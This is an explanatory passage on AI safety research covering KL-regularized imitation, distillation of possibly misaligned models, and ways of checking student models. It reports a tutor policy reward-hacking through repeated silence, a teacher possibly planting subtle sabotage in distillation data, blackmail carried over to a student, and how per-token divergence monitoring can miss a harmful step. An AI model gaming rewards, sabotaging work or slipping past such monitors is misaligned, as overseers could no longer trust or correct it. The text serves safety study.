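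The tutor learned to send empty messages, which tended to get empty replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The policy used most of its KL budget on the first few empty messages. After those, Mixtral assigned high probability to more of them, so continuing added very little KL. Plain Mixtral beat the 10-nat policy in 84.7% of GPT-3.5's transcript comparisons and the 20-nat policy in 88.7%.

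A limit of 10 nats allows the tutor to consistently behave in a way that the base model would in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human tutors would respond to a pupil with repeated silence. They also found that silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, although the divergence per token was lower. A developer who monitors only the average divergence per token could miss such a switch to silence.

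The experiment supports only part of the theory. The alarming step in the theorem is that a behavior can be simple because it maximizes reward. Silence was an easy pattern for Mixtral to continue, but not for that reason. Mixtral also isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator. In robotics, imitators can have the opposite problem and become overconfident away from their demonstrations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2021) found that this made KL-regularized learning less effective, and fixed it with a different class of imitator. A penalty for diverging from an overconfident imitator may be strict in novel states, but it could hold the policy to an action nobody demonstrated.

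Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the divergence from the imitator that asks for help. This imitator gives each action a probability no higher than the trusted demonstrator does, as long as the true demonstrator is among its serious candidates. A policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrator. They summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody has a practical way to build this imitator for language models, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a mistake could be catastrophic.

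Readers of a post about *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* pointed out another limitation. One noted that the plan stops working when the developer wants an AI to do something no person could do. The paper already concedes this and aims for performance that is only somewhat superhuman. Another reader argued that people can often judge results even when they couldn't judge the steps. They would reward a cure for malaria, for instance, even if it involved steps they would never have taken themselves. A third compared the silent tutor to adversarial images, where a small allowed change is enough to exploit a flawed model.

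The problem here comes from optimizing a reward on top of an imitator. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that advanced systems trained only to imitate people probably wouldn't cause human extinction. They reject six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking control of the whole. Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, a derived model could still fail in less extreme ways, such as misusing a password.

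### Distilling a suspect model

Distillation doesn't copy everything, which could be an advantage if the teacher has bad traits. In Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, Ryan Greenblatt considers a developer who has a powerful model that may be seriously misaligned and a weaker model that almost certainly isn't. The developer trains the weaker model on selected rollouts of the powerful one, hoping to transfer its abilities without its motives. The weaker model could be the powerful one's own base model, from before reinforcement learning.

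The main reason for hope is that the developer can choose the data. During the original training, a model may have had to learn in environments where it often cheated to get a higher reward. Removing those rollouts would also have removed much of what it learned. Once the model is capable, it can produce new rollouts on almost any task, and the developer can train it not to cheat on those tasks and filter out the rollouts where it still does. The filter doesn't have to be as strong as one used during reinforcement learning, because the original model isn't training to get past it.

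Another advantage is that copying the results of reinforcement learning takes few resources, so the developer can try several versions if some test shows which ones worked. Greenblatt is less sure how many resources it takes to reproduce what a model learned in pretraining.

A more speculative hope is that the student would learn to predict what several possible models might do, rather than become a single model with consistent goals. Some of those predicted models would make mistakes that the developer could catch. But the student might also very accurately predict the teacher's behavior in new situations, including its rare failures.

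Greenblatt lists several ways the method could fail:

- The data could still contain harmful behavior that is too subtle for the filter, such as undetected cheating or quietly sabotaged research. The teacher might even have put it there deliberately.
- Harmless data could carry enough information about the teacher for the student to develop a similar internal structure, and with it similar motives.
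- The original cause of the misalignment could still be present. If training any sufficiently capable model tends to produce bad motives, changing the data won't help.

Experiments give some support to the second concern, since filtered answers from Gemini still passed blackmail on to the student. The first and third concerns are harder to test with current models. For the first, Greenblatt suggests asking the student about its training data as it learns, because there may be a period when it understands the sabotage but hasn't yet adopted the teacher's motives.

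Banks, in *Reversing Emergent Misalignment Using Simple Self-Distillation*, tested a simpler form of cleaning by training a deliberately misaligned model on its own answers for ten rounds, leaving out its least likely tokens each time. The model's rate of misaligned answers fell by 23%. The method can help when the bad tokens are unlikely, but reinforces them when they are common. The result comes from one model and one random seed.

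### Could an aligned teacher produce a misaligned student?

Redwood Research's *The distillation double bind* (2026) argues that distilling a suspect model is useful whether or not its misalignment transfers to the student. A misaligned student may be easier to catch than its teacher, and a student that doesn't inherit the misalignment may be a capable and harmless replacement.

A reader asked whether an aligned teacher could accidentally produce a misaligned student. The reply on the Redwood Research blog was that this seems "pretty unlikely". The more often it happens, the less a developer can infer about the teacher from a misaligned student. Suppose the teacher has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned teacher produces a visibly misaligned student half the time. If an aligned teacher does so 1% of the time, seeing a misaligned student raises the probability that the teacher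 is misaligned to 85%. If an aligned teacher does so 10% of the time, the probability rises to only 36%.

The disagreement depends partly on what "misaligned" means. If it includes helping with harmful requests, a well-behaved teacher can produce a worse student, as happened in the experiments with harmless instructions. If it means pursuing hidden goals against the developer's wishes, the reply seems reasonable, because nothing in an aligned teacher's data would favor such goals. But the student's starting weights or later training could still produce them, and the refusal experiments don't test for this.

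### Checks on the student itself

The most direct check is to run the student and grade its behavior as the overseers graded the teacher's. This covers the states the student's own actions lead to. But even if 10,000 independent rollouts contain no failures, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as one in 3,300. As *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) notes, sufficiently rare failures can escape detection even when deployment inputs are just like test inputs.

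People can't read millions of rollouts, but the teacher can score them. For each of the student's tokens, the developer compares the probabilities that the two models gave it. Suppose the student logs in with a stranger's password, and it gave that step a probability of 0.9 while the teacher gave it 0.001. The log probabilities differ by 6.8 nats. Averaged over a 500-token answer in which the models otherwise agree, the difference is only 0.014 nats per token, which would look like a near-perfect match. The developer should therefore check the largest disagreements and each rollout's total, as well as the average.

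The teacher's scores can't reveal mistakes that both models make. They are also less reliable once the student has written something the teacher would be unlikely to produce, such as a repetition loop or half of a harmful answer. The first large disagreement in a rollout is often more informative than later ones.

Someone then has to examine the disagreements. Many will be harmless differences in wording, and in some the student will be right. It makes sense to start with disagreements that involve passwords, payments or other actions that are hard to undo. It also makes sense to check a random sample of cases where the models agree, because the teacher may be wrong in those too. If the student is more capable than both its teacher and the people checking it, those people may not be able to tell which model made the better choice.

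All of these checks depend on where the rollouts start, so the developer should also choose starting states that differ from the training data. One way is to list what never changed during training, such as the language, the date, the system prompt or the available tools, and change each in turn. Another is to create rare but important situations, for example by putting a password in a test database. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, people searched for failures more actively, using software tools to rewrite stories until a classifier failed to notice that someone got hurt. The classifier then trained on those examples.

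Such tests can miss a feature that nobody thought to change, or a combination of changes that causes a failure when no single change does. A model may also fail so rarely that even an extensive search finds no example. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that such a model can still have a higher probability of catastrophic behavior than a harmless one. This is a reason to look for ways to estimate that probability without first finding a failure.
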